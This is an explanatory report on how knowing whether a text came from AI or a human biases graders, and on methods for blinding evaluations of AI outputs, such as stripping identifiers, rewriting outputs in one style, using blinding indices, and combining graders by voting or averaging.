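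Summarization is the closest of these tasks to factual work. Graders had the whole article in front of them and judged which summary gave the most relevant information clearly. The true labels still shifted their judgments about as much as they shifted those of graders reading persuasive essays, so being able to check the summaries against the article did little to reduce the labels' influence here.

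Graders' attention may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Haverals and Martin dropped 22 people who failed attention checks. Zhu and colleagues threw out answers that took under 20 seconds, and paid 42 to 60 cents for a task that usually took three or four minutes. A grader who skims two texts has little to go on except the label. The labels in Zhu and colleagues' experiment named no human author, so the source effect doesn't depend on a famous name like Queneau's.

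### An experiment that found no reliable effect

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found a different result with short fiction. Each person read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", or to Claude, or had no author line. People then rated the story from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it.

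Among the 254 people analyzed, the average rating across the four questions was 4.72 for the 77 who saw the human label, 4.52 for the 83 who saw the AI label and 4.37 for the 94 who saw no label. None of the differences was statistically significant. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 0.20-point advantage for the human label over the AI label, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.64.

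Whether this contradicts Haverals and Martin depends on how a rating compares with a choice between two passages. One way to put them on the same scale is to suppose that a grader's impression of a passage varies with standard deviation σ, and that a human label raises the impression by δ compared with an AI label. Swapping both labels in a pair shifts the difference between the two impressions by 2δ. That difference has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so

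**2δ / (√2 σ) = z(0.615) − z(0.478) = 0.35**

where z(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. This gives δ of about 0.25σ. The same sum for the three tasks of Zhu and colleagues gives 0.6σ to 0.7σ.

In these units, the short-fiction experiment found an effect of 0.14, with an interval from about −0.17 to 0.45, which is compatible with the effect in the literary experiment. With around 80 people per label, it had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 at the usual significance level. A reliable test, with an 80% chance, would have needed about 250 people per label. Todasco and Cesare note that their sample was too small to detect small effects.

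The result is harder to reconcile with the much larger effects that Zhu and colleagues found. Even that conflict is less certain than the interval suggests, because ratings also vary with how generously each person uses the scale. This extra variation would make the same shift look smaller in standard deviations than it does when people choose between two texts.

The relevant comparison for blinding is again between the true label and no label. Claude had written both stories, so "AI" was the true label, and stories with that label scored 0.15 points higher than stories with no author line, with an interval from about −0.29 to 0.59. Omitting the author line may itself have affected scores. The analysis also excluded 43 people who could not recall the author they had seen, and these losses were heaviest for one of the two stories under the human label. The experiment gives little reason to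 believe there is a large penalty for AI fiction, though a modest one remains possible.

A label might affect enjoyment by changing how much effort people think went into a story. People guessed that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on the story and Claude about 6, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. The label clearly changed beliefs about effort, but the link between imagined effort and enjoyment is only a correlation. Enjoying a story could just as well make people think more work had gone into it.

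People who felt positive about AI were much more willing than others to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, but attitudes to AI made less difference for stories labelled as human-written. The average effect of knowing the source can therefore be near zero even when it raises some people's grades and lowers others'. Three graders from a team enthusiastic about AI could produce a large bias that would not appear in a broad sample.

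Familiarity with AI is not a dependable safeguard either. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, found that people who knew more about AI reacted less badly to learning that an author had used it. But in a different experiment, where people read a description of AI models before using them, neither frequent chatbot use nor comfort with chatbots detectably changed the description's effect.

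### Expectations about a particular model

That experiment concerned the reputation of individual models, which matters when every output in an evaluation comes from an AI. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first saw a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw an accurate page, a third saw a page describing a stronger model than the one they would use, and the rest saw a page describing a weaker one.

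Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. This gap is not surprising, since the description was all they had to go on. Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap then narrowed but did not close. They give no group averages or significance test for the ratings after use, so the size of the lasting effect is unclear.

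The design also makes that lasting gap hard to interpret. The best model could not be described as better than it was, or the worst as worse, so two-thirds of the people who read a flattering description used one of the weakest models, and two-thirds of those who read an unflattering one used one of the strongest. Only the two middle models appeared under both kinds of description, with 18 people on each side. But real differences between the models would have pushed the two groups' opinions together, so a gap that survived three tasks would be fairly strong evidence of a lasting bias, if a proper test confirmed it.

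GPT-5 scored the finished work. Stronger models led to better work, while the description made no detectable difference. The change in people's opinions of the model was unrelated to the score of their work but closely related to whether the model had met their expectations. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model. That conclusion is too strong for the data, because quality scores this noisy would correlate weakly with almost anything. GPT-5's scores correlated with human graders' scores at only about 0.30, and the human graders' scores correlated with one another at about the same level.

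Expectations can also push a grade in the opposite direction. On the acronym task, people who expected a weak model were more likely to report that it had exceeded their expectations. So a flattering description can raise scores on "How intelligent is this model?" and lower them on "Did it do as well as you hoped?" An organiser who shows model names can't assume that a famous model will benefit.

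Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or, if that isn't possible, measuring what each grader expects and adjusting for it. Adjustment is the weaker option because it depends on a short questionnaire capturing everything the grader associates with the name. It may be the only option when customers give ratings inside a product that displays its name.

### Learning the source after grading

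Nakano and colleagues studied what happens when people are told a text's source after rating it once. They had 261 Japanese crowdworkers read texts ranging from apology letters to encyclopaedia entries and rate the supposed author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited a randomly chosen percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the sentences concerned, and asked the same questions again. AI had in fact written all of the texts.

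Across 990 such evaluations, opinions of the author fell further as the announced percentage rose. Ratings of trust, caring and likability fell most for personal writing, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. One reader wrote that any use of AI in an apology letter made its sincerity questionable.

These results are weak evidence of how much knowing the source changes a grade, because people were judging the author and not the text. Someone who lets a machine write their apology may be less sincere, and a reader who thinks so has not made an error. The before-and-after design also encourages people to change their answers, since someone who is given one new fact and then asked the same questions again can guess what the researchers are looking for.

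The 0% condition is a useful check on this because people in it received no bad news. They learned that no AI was involved, and many wrote that they now admired the author more. Nakano and colleagues compare this to the premium on handmade goods. Blinding an evaluation that compares AI with people therefore means removing the "human" label as well as the "AI" label. A "human" label left in place could still raise the grades of those outputs, and would tell graders where the unlabelled ones came from.

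### Expert graders

All of these experiments used members of the public, while many AI evaluations rely on doctors, lawyers or programmers. Experts might be less influenced by labels because they have firmer standards. Or they might react more strongly, since they have opinions about what AI gets wrong in their field and sometimes a professional stake in the result.

There is little direct evidence. The survey of code reviewers described earlier asked experts about technical work, but it recorded their intentions rather than grades. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led at the University of Cambridge, comes closer to real grading. In nine focus groups, 14 staff and 11 students looked at examples of essay feedback from people and from AI. After the researchers revealed the source of each example, the participants disagreed about which feedback was better. Some preferred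 the longer, more detailed feedback, and others found it off-putting.

The OpRaise report can't show whether the label had an effect, because it contains no scores from before and after the source was known and no comparison group that never learned it. The discussions do suggest that the word "AI" mattered to people. Some students expected to feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, and some participants thought that calling the system a specialised marking tool would inspire more confidence than calling it AI marking. People were also less tolerant of differences between human and AI marks than of differences between human markers. They felt that many human markers were entitled to their own judgment.

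### Blinded and unblinded graders in medical trials

Medicine has much better evidence on trained graders. In many trials, a clinician called an outcome assessor judges results such as whether a wound has healed or how severe a patient's symptoms are. An unblinded assessor knows which patients received the new treatment and may hope that it works. Knowing the treatment can affect a grade through the same mechanism as knowing the author.

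The cleanest comparison of blinded and unblinded graders comes from trials that used both for the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes and compared odds ratios, meaning the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded graders was 0.64 times the one from blinded graders (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the treatment looked considerably better to graders who knew who had received it.

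Changing very few verdicts can greatly exaggerate a treatment's effect. In an invented trial with 100 patients in each group, blinded graders record a bad outcome for 40 treated patients and 45 untreated ones, an odds ratio of 0.81. Unblinded graders agree with them on 97% of patients, all but six. They judge three treated patients more leniently and three untreated ones more strictly, so the counts become 37 and 48. The odds ratio falls to 0.64, and the apparent benefit grows from 5 patients per hundred to 11. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found something similar in the real trials, where changed verdicts on a median of about 3% of patients accounted for the exaggeration. High agreement between a blinded and an unblinded grader therefore doesn't prove that blinding is unnecessary, because a few disagreements that all favour one side distort the result more than many random ones.

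In a companion review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), Hróbjartsson and colleagues did the same for outcomes on a numerical scale. Across 16 trials with subjective outcomes, unblinded graders exaggerated the treatment effect by 68%. The percentage is large partly because the treatment effects were modest. In absolute terms, the bias was 0.23 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.40. The literary experiment implies a similar bias of 0.25 standard deviations for an authorship label, but the settings are so different that the match could easily be a coincidence.

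Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) then reported a result that seems to contradict this. Their MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of trials on the same question). Within each meta-analysis, they compared blinded trials with unblinded ones. They found no evidence that treatment effects differed on average, whether the unblinded people were patients, care providers or outcome assessors.

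The two designs measure different things. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded grades of the same patients, so differences between trials could not distort the comparison. But using both kinds of grader is expensive, so few trials do it, and the organisers of those that do probably already suspected judgment would be a problem. The figures from Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore show how much a lack of blinding can change grades when outcomes are subjective, but they are a poor guide to the average trial.

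MetaBLIND covers a far wider range of trials, but it compares different trials with each other. A trial with blinded graders may also have sicker patients, a different dose or better management, and any of these could hide or mimic an effect of blinding. Reports of who was blinded are often vague, and some graders who are supposed to be blinded work out the treatment anyway. Both problems make the two groups of trials more alike in their actual blinding, which pulls the estimated difference towards zero.

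The average would also be close to zero if the bias varied in direction. Graders may favour a new drug in one trial and distrust it in another, just as the ratings of readers who like AI and readers who dislike it moved in opposite directions in the short-fiction experiment. Such biases would cancel across trials, but not within a single trial. Moustgaard and colleagues said that blinding might matter less than people believe, but that confounding or imprecision might also explain their result. They advised trial organisers to keep using blinding.

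So both findings can be true, with a bias that is large for some subjective judgments, small for many others and not always in the same direction. The organisers of an AI evaluation can measure the bias in their own evaluation by showing the true labels to a random half of the graders and hiding them from the rest. Detecting a 7.5-percentage-point shift in choices with 80% probability takes roughly 700 independent choices with labels and 700 without, so finding no difference in a pilot with 50 of each doesn't justify leaving the labels on.

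## How a blinded evaluation is run, and how graders still guess the source

To hide where an output came from, the organiser makes a separate copy for grading, removes whatever identifies the source and gives the copy a code. The graders don't see the list that matches codes to sources until they have finished. Most of this is clerical work, but it is hard to handle features that both identify an output's source and affect its quality, because removing them changes what the graders judge.

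### Preparing the copies

In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two vascular surgeons graded 110 answers. Five public chatbots had each answered 22 questions that a patient might ask about blood vessel disease or surgery. The grading copies omitted model names, interface labels, branding and anything else that explicitly identified the model, along with leftover formatting characters and bullet symbols. They kept the wording, headings, paragraph breaks, list order, citations and disclaimers.

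Some of what they kept could help a surgeon recognise a chatbot, but the graders needed to see the citations because one of the scoring systems gave credit for visible attribution. In the DeepSeek study described earlier, Yang and colleagues put every answer into plain text. That hides more clues to the source, but graders then can't credit a model for a clear layout.

Each of the 110 answers had its own code. With one code per model, a surgeon who noticed that "Model C" kept giving careful answers might start to expect them.

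Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the answers within each question. Graders can become stricter or more tired as they work, and if they graded all of one chatbot's answers first, that drift would look like a difference between chatbots. Position also matters when graders compare two outputs side by side. If they choose the left-hand output 55% of the time when the two are equally good, an AI that always appears on the left has a ten-point advantage. Choosing the side at random for each pair removes this advantage on average.

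A separate index linked the surgeons' scores to the original answers after scoring. Ideally, the person who keeps such an index has no contact with the graders, and nobody opens it until the grades are final and the team has decided which grades to exclude and how to analyse the rest. Otherwise, someone who sees that a favoured model did badly may find reasons to have those grades rechecked, but is unlikely to do the same where the model did well.

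### Unlabelled work in GDPval

Blinding is harder when the outputs are files. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had based on their own work. The outputs included slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the pieces and gave detailed reasons. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three graders compared each output with a human professional's work, making nine comparisons per model for each task. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, though current models are much stronger.

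The researchers removed model names from filenames, but a file can also store its author, its creation time and the program that made it. In one GDPval experiment, GPT-5 had instructions to make every PDF with LibreOffice, a free office suite, and a PDF's properties normally record the program used. Unless the organiser clears those properties, a grader who checks them could distinguish such a file from one that a human professional made in Word.

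An evaluation can hide whether an output came from a person or an AI only if it includes human work. If graders know that all the outputs came from AI, the organiser can only hide which model made each one. This distinction matters for the research group Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own work tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes holding AI to the standards expected of human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models in the next round met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra's hand-graded work averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's.

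Hiding the models' names would keep graders' opinions of the two companies from affecting that 17-point gap. If the graders were harder on AI work in general, though, the comparison with the employee standard would still be biased. Without evidence that Epoch's graders were blinded, it is safer to assume that both results could include a source effect. Still, the gap seems too large to come from the names alone, and the graders had a written standard to apply.

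### How GDPval calculated its 71% agreement

GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, by a measure that differs from ordinary percent agreement. A grader's verdict on a comparison becomes a number H, which is 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders,

**agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|**

Two graders' agreement scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they prefer opposite outputs, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. If one grader prefers the model's work, another prefers the human's and a third calls it a tie, the three pairs score 0, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.33. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged the pairs for each output and then averaged across outputs, which gave 70.8% agreement. They calculated this figure for comparison with their automated grader, which agreed with people 65.7% of the time, and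 left out 12 tasks that the automated grader could not handle reliably.

The 71% agreement figure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other states a preference, so two graders did not necessarily give the same verdict in 71% of cases. The figure is also not corrected for chance. The researchers considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable because the verdicts are on an ordered scale, but this is a weak reason, since weighted kappa and alpha both work with ordered scales.

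The published figures allow a rough correction for chance. If two graders used each verdict as often as each other but their verdicts were unrelated, they would still score at least 50% on this measure. Taking 50% as the chance level gives (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42. This is the most favourable value, because the chance level would be higher and the result lower if the graders favoured one verdict.

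Lopsided verdicts also complicate comparisons between models. Graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because those models' work was easier to tell from a human's and less likely to win. Some of the agreement can also be explained by chance. GPT-4o's work beat the human's 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked GPT-4o at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would agree 52% of the time.

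### What gives the source away

GDPval's graders saw no labels, but they may have recognised some of the models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. They left these traits in to avoid altering the style or content of the work. Deleting a model's own name would do little harm in most tasks, but the other habits are harder to remove without rewriting. Zhong and colleagues give a similar warning about their chatbots.

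Some clues to an output's source are also faults in the work. Until the GDPval team improved its instructions to the model, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A client would be right to mark these down, so the organiser can't remove them. But a grader who had seen the squares in several files, and knew which model tended to produce them, could immediately identify the source of the next file that contained them.

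The public is not very good at recognising AI work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test with 50 pictures, in which the median person classified 60% correctly. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), people read justifications for moral and everyday choices and tried to tell which came from AI. Their accuracy was above chance but below 75%.

Frequent users of chatbots can do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed such people 300 non-fiction articles. The majority verdict of five of them was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles or tried to make them sound human. The five relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, but also noticed formality and a lack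 of originality. A majority of five is usually more accurate than one person, and an article offers more clues than a short answer. Still, people who regularly grade AI outputs probably resemble these readers more than they resemble the general public, so removing the names may not be enough to blind them.

### Why graders' guesses go with their grades

A grader's guess about the source matters if it changes the grade. When there are no labels, people tend to prefer work they believe a human made. In the picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed, 11,123 participants, mostly readers of a blog, judged whether each picture was made by a human and then named a favourite. AI had made 26 of the 50 pictures. Among the 9,152 participants who named a favourite whose source they had also judged, 76.6% had called it human-made. Other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.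 After adjusting for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and for how human each picture looked to everyone, the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for favourites made by AI (21.8 points) and by people (22.4).

Garcia and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral reasoning. People agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, whether or not they were right about the source.

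These results are consistent with the idea that believing AI made a picture lowers its grade, as labels do, but they don't establish it, because nobody assigned the beliefs at random. People who love a picture might instead conclude that only a human could have made it, which Chen and colleagues call the "beauty-is-human" inference.

The order of the questions doesn't show whether judgments of quality influenced guesses about the source or the reverse. People in the picture test chose their favourite after judging every source, so they could have chosen from the pictures they already believed were human. To check the opposite order, Chen and colleagues reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing its author. For each extra point a poem received on a seven-point quality scale, the chance of a "human" guess was 11.5 percentage points higher. Readers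 stated their guess too late for it to influence the rating, but they may have suspected who wrote the poem as soon as they began reading, and that suspicion could have influenced the rating.

A feature of the work can also affect both the grader's guess about the source and the grade. In the moral Turing test, cost-benefit language, with words such as "lives" and "save", influenced both people's guesses and their agreement. Someone who objects to weighing lives against each other would reject such an argument from anyone. If they also think it is typical of AI, their guess and grade will be correlated even if neither caused the other. People may also want their two answers to be consistent.

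The strongest evidence that beliefs about the source affect ratings comes from comparing those beliefs with labels. In the poetry experiment, people rated poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI-written. Other participants were given an author for every poem, and those who saw a named poet gave ratings 0.81 points higher than those who were told that an AI program had written it. The similar sizes suggest that a private belief could affect ratings much as a label does. But a gap would also appear if people inferred a human author from a poem's quality, and that gap could be about as large.

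Inferring the author from quality worked poorly for these poems. People rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30 against 4.18) and identified the author correctly only 47.3% of the time.

An organiser shouldn't statistically adjust grades for graders' guesses about the source. Suppose graders give an AI-written report a low grade because it contains invented facts, and guess that AI wrote it for the same reason. The adjustment would treat part of the low grade as prejudice and raise the grade, even though it was deserved.

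### Rewriting everything in one style

Organisers can make guessing harder by having an AI model rewrite every output in the same style. Si, Yang and Hashimoto did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), which compared AI's research ideas with those of language technology researchers. A model put all the ideas into the same format and tone, and one of the study's researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The graders in the main study rated the AI ideas as more novel.

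*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, later tested how the ideas worked out in practice. In the study, 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them at random, and other researchers graded the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Grades for the AI ideas fell much more than grades for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. The original blinding may still have hidden the source well, but hiding the source doesn't show graders whether an idea will work.

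King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used rewriting as a check on an AI judge. Paid human experts had written 134 reviews of 124 draft papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged which review in each pair was better. It judged every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Judging pairs twice suits AI judges better than people, because a person would remember the first round. The AI reviews ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every aspect of reviewing the study considered.

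AI judges sometimes prefer text by other AI models, which could explain the AI reviews' advantage. King and Worthington therefore rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage after this change, and also among pairs of similar length. A preference for AI phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result. But only the human reviews were rewritten, so any good point that the rewriting blurred counted against them alone. Rewriting both sets of reviews the same way would be fairer.

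Three former journal editors also compared ten of the pairs. Turner reports that nobody had told them one review in each pair came from AI, and that they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Not mentioning AI is stronger blinding than hiding names, because it gives the editors less reason to look for AI, although an editor in 2026 might well suspect it. If all 30 judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the AI's share would be about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is greater because the three editors judged the same ten pairs, but the result still clearly favours the AI.

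Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports signs that the people who checked the AI judge's results were not specialists in the papers' subjects. If this applies to the editors, they could more easily tell whether a review looked thorough than whether its criticisms were right, and fluent writing may have swayed them. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports a somewhat reassuring result from a separate check, in which the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews. Erz also objects that an AI generated the list of qualities on which the AI judge compared the reviews. If that list favours what AI reviews do well, neither blinding nor rewriting would correct for that.

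Rewriting can also fail to hide the source. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) describes an earlier version of its experiment in which GPT-3.5 shortened AI answers, added typos and imitated human examples. The rewritten answers no longer differed significantly from human answers in length or number of typos, but a new group of people still recognised the source well above chance. Their average accuracy was 0.93 standard deviations above guessing, compared with 1.19 for the group that read the original answers. They also still agreed less with answers they believed came from AI. These people knew they would see both kinds of answer and earned five cents for each correct guess, so they had more reason to look for clues than most graders do.

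The main drawback of rewriting is that style may be part of the quality graders should judge. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Putting all the work into one layout would have hidden a difference a client would pay for.

Style may also affect how people judge moral explanations. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), people compared explanations by students and by ChatGPT of why an action was wrong, and rated ChatGPT's higher on most qualities. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style. If that is correct, a study of moral reasoning should rewrite the answers in a common style before grading, while a study of which answer readers find more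 helpful should keep the original wording, because readers will see the style too.

When it isn't clear which question matters, the organiser can give the original outputs to some graders and the rewritten ones to others. The difference between the two sets of grades shows how much the rewriting affected the grades, including through any damage it did to the outputs. It doesn't show whether graders liked a model's style or recognised the model by it.

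### Asking graders to guess

An easier check is to leave the outputs as they are and ask graders where they think each one came from. Graders should guess only after all the grades are final, because someone who has to guess after the first output will probably look for clues in the second. The poetry experiment has this weakness, since people guessed after every poem and had already been told in the consent form that the study was about authorship. Aharoni and colleagues avoided the problem by first having people rate all the passages on the assumption that humans had written them. They then revealed that a computer had written some and asked which ones.

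It also helps to ask graders why they guessed as they did. A grader who mentions em dashes has found a clue that the blinding missed, while one who says the work was too good for AI may only be repeating the grade. In the picture test, 80% of explanations that mentioned beauty, emotion or meaning accompanied a guess of "human", compared with 33% of those that mentioned technical clues such as badly drawn hands.

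But people don't always give the reasons that matter. Even when explaining a verdict on their own favourite, only 7.7% mentioned its merit in words that Chen and colleagues' keyword search could detect. Stated reasons are therefore useful for finding leaks, but they can't rule out that people based their guesses on what they liked.

### A blinding index

Medical researchers summarise such guesses with a blinding index. The version that the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004 gives a separate value for each treatment, or here for each source:

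**BI = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"**

The index is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. In an invented evaluation, graders answer the question for 100 AI outputs and 100 human ones:

| True source | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40 |
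| Human | 35 | 45 | 20 | (45 − 35) / 100 = 0.10 |

For a source with *n* answers, the standard error is √[(share who guessed − BI²) / *n*]. For the AI outputs it is √[(0.80 − 0.16) / 100] = 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.56. The graders clearly identified some of the AI outputs. For the human outputs the interval is −0.07 to 0.27, which is compatible with guessing. Both intervals are too narrow if each grader guesses about many outputs.

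Separate index values for AI and human outputs show more than overall accuracy does, but a grader's tendency to favour one answer affects both values. A grader who labels every output as AI gets an index of 1 for the AI outputs and −1 for the human ones without recognising the source of any output. The average of the two values, 0 in this case, is a better measure of whether graders can tell the sources apart.

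The picture test and the poetry experiment show how liking can distort the separate values. These indices are calculated from Chen and colleagues' published percentages:

| Works judged | Human works called human | AI works called human | Index, human works | Index, AI works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 pictures | 63% | 42% | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| People's own favourites | 87% | 68% | 0.74 | −0.36 | 0.19 |
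| The same pictures, judged by others | 65% | 46% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Ten poems | 55% | 61% | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.06 |

People were no better at telling human from AI work among their favourite pictures than others were with the same pictures. They called more of their favourites human, whichever source had made them, which raised the index for human-made pictures and lowered the index for AI pictures. An organiser who looked only at the favourite human-made pictures would find an index of 0.74 and wrongly conclude that the blinding had failed badly. The same could happen in an evaluation where one source's work is much better than the other's.

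Partly because of such problems, medical researchers disagree about whether to test blinding this way. The 2010 CONSORT guideline dropped an earlier request for trial reports to include how well the blinding had worked, because of doubts about the validity of these tests. For AI evaluations, the graders' guesses still seem worth collecting because doing so takes little effort and can reveal a leak that is easy to fix before the next round.

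An index also doesn't measure how much the guesses changed the grades. For a rough estimate, the organiser can multiply it by the effect of a true label. If graders recognise about 40% of the AI outputs and a label would shift their choices by 7.5 percentage points, as in the literary experiment, recognition might shift the overall result by about 3 points. This assumes a confident guess affects a grader as much as being told, which nobody has established for expert graders. A shift that size could decide a close contest between two models, but it could not explain a result like the editors' 26 out of 30.

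## Averaging and voting over independent grades

Hiding the source of an output does not correct for a grader's strictness, inattention or bad luck, so organisers often have several people grade the same output. In the simplest arrangement, no grader sees another's grade, and the organiser takes the majority of yes-or-no verdicts or the average of numerical scores.

### What a majority vote does to accuracy

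Suppose three graders judge whether an AI's answer is correct. Each is right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. All three are right 0.7³ = 0.343 of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 of the time, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. For an odd number *n* of graders who are each right with probability *p*, the general formula is

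**P(majority right) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from (n + 1)/2 to n**

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* graders out of *n*.

| Each grader is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

An even number of graders is inefficient for majority voting. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority vote of four graders who are each right 70% of the time is exactly as accurate as that of three.

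Voting makes things worse in the bottom row, where each grader is wrong more often than right. Even good graders can be wrong more often than right on particular outputs, such as an answer with a mistake that most people miss. Suppose four-fifths of the outputs are ordinary and the rest are misleading, and graders are right 90% of the time on the ordinary ones and 40% of the time on the misleading ones. One grader is right 80% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 86% of the time. Larger panels do worse, and a panel of several hundred would get nearly every ordinary output right and nearly every misleading one wrong, which brings its accuracy back down to 80%.

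A simple majority can also be the wrong rule when one verdict is rare. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, considered graders who choose between two categories and are all equally accurate on both. They proved that a majority vote makes as few mistakes as possible only if each category is more common than the graders' error rate. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful and graders are wrong 10% of the time. When two graders out of three call an answer harmful, the chance that it really is harmful is

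**(0.05 × 0.9² × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1² × 0.9) = 0.32**

The fewest mistakes would come from calling an answer harmful only when all three graders do.

That calculation treats a missed harmful answer as no worse than a false alarm, which few safety teams would accept. They might prefer to flag an answer if any grader objects. With five graders who each catch 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, this rule catches 99.8% of harmful answers but also flags 23% of safe ones. A majority rule catches 84% and wrongly flags about 0.1%. The organiser should choose the threshold before seeing the grades, because the choice can easily change which AI model looks safer.

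### What averaging does to scores

For numerical scores, the benefit of averaging appears in the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in grades that comes from differences between outputs. If one grader's ICC is ICC₁, the ICC for the average of *k* graders is

**ICCₖ = k × ICC₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁]**

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It is equivalent to the earlier formula for ICC(A,k) but uses only the single-grader ICC and the number of graders.

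Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, put 42 patient questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots, which gave 252 answers. Five clinicians trained for 90 minutes, practised on 30 answers to other questions and discussed their differences. Each then graded all 252 answers alone, without knowing which chatbot had written them. The researchers locked the grades before combining them. They decided by majority vote whether each answer was safe, and averaged the other grades.

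The table compares the published ICCs for five graders with the formula's predictions. DISCERN, EQIP, JAMA and GQS are standard checklists or scales for health information.

| Measure | One grader | Five graders, by formula | Five graders, published | Graders needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.647 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 5 |
| Empathy | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 8 |
| DISCERN | 0.841 | 0.964 | 0.963 | 2 |
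| EQIP | 0.855 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 2 |
| JAMA | 0.850 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 2 |
| GQS | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 5 |

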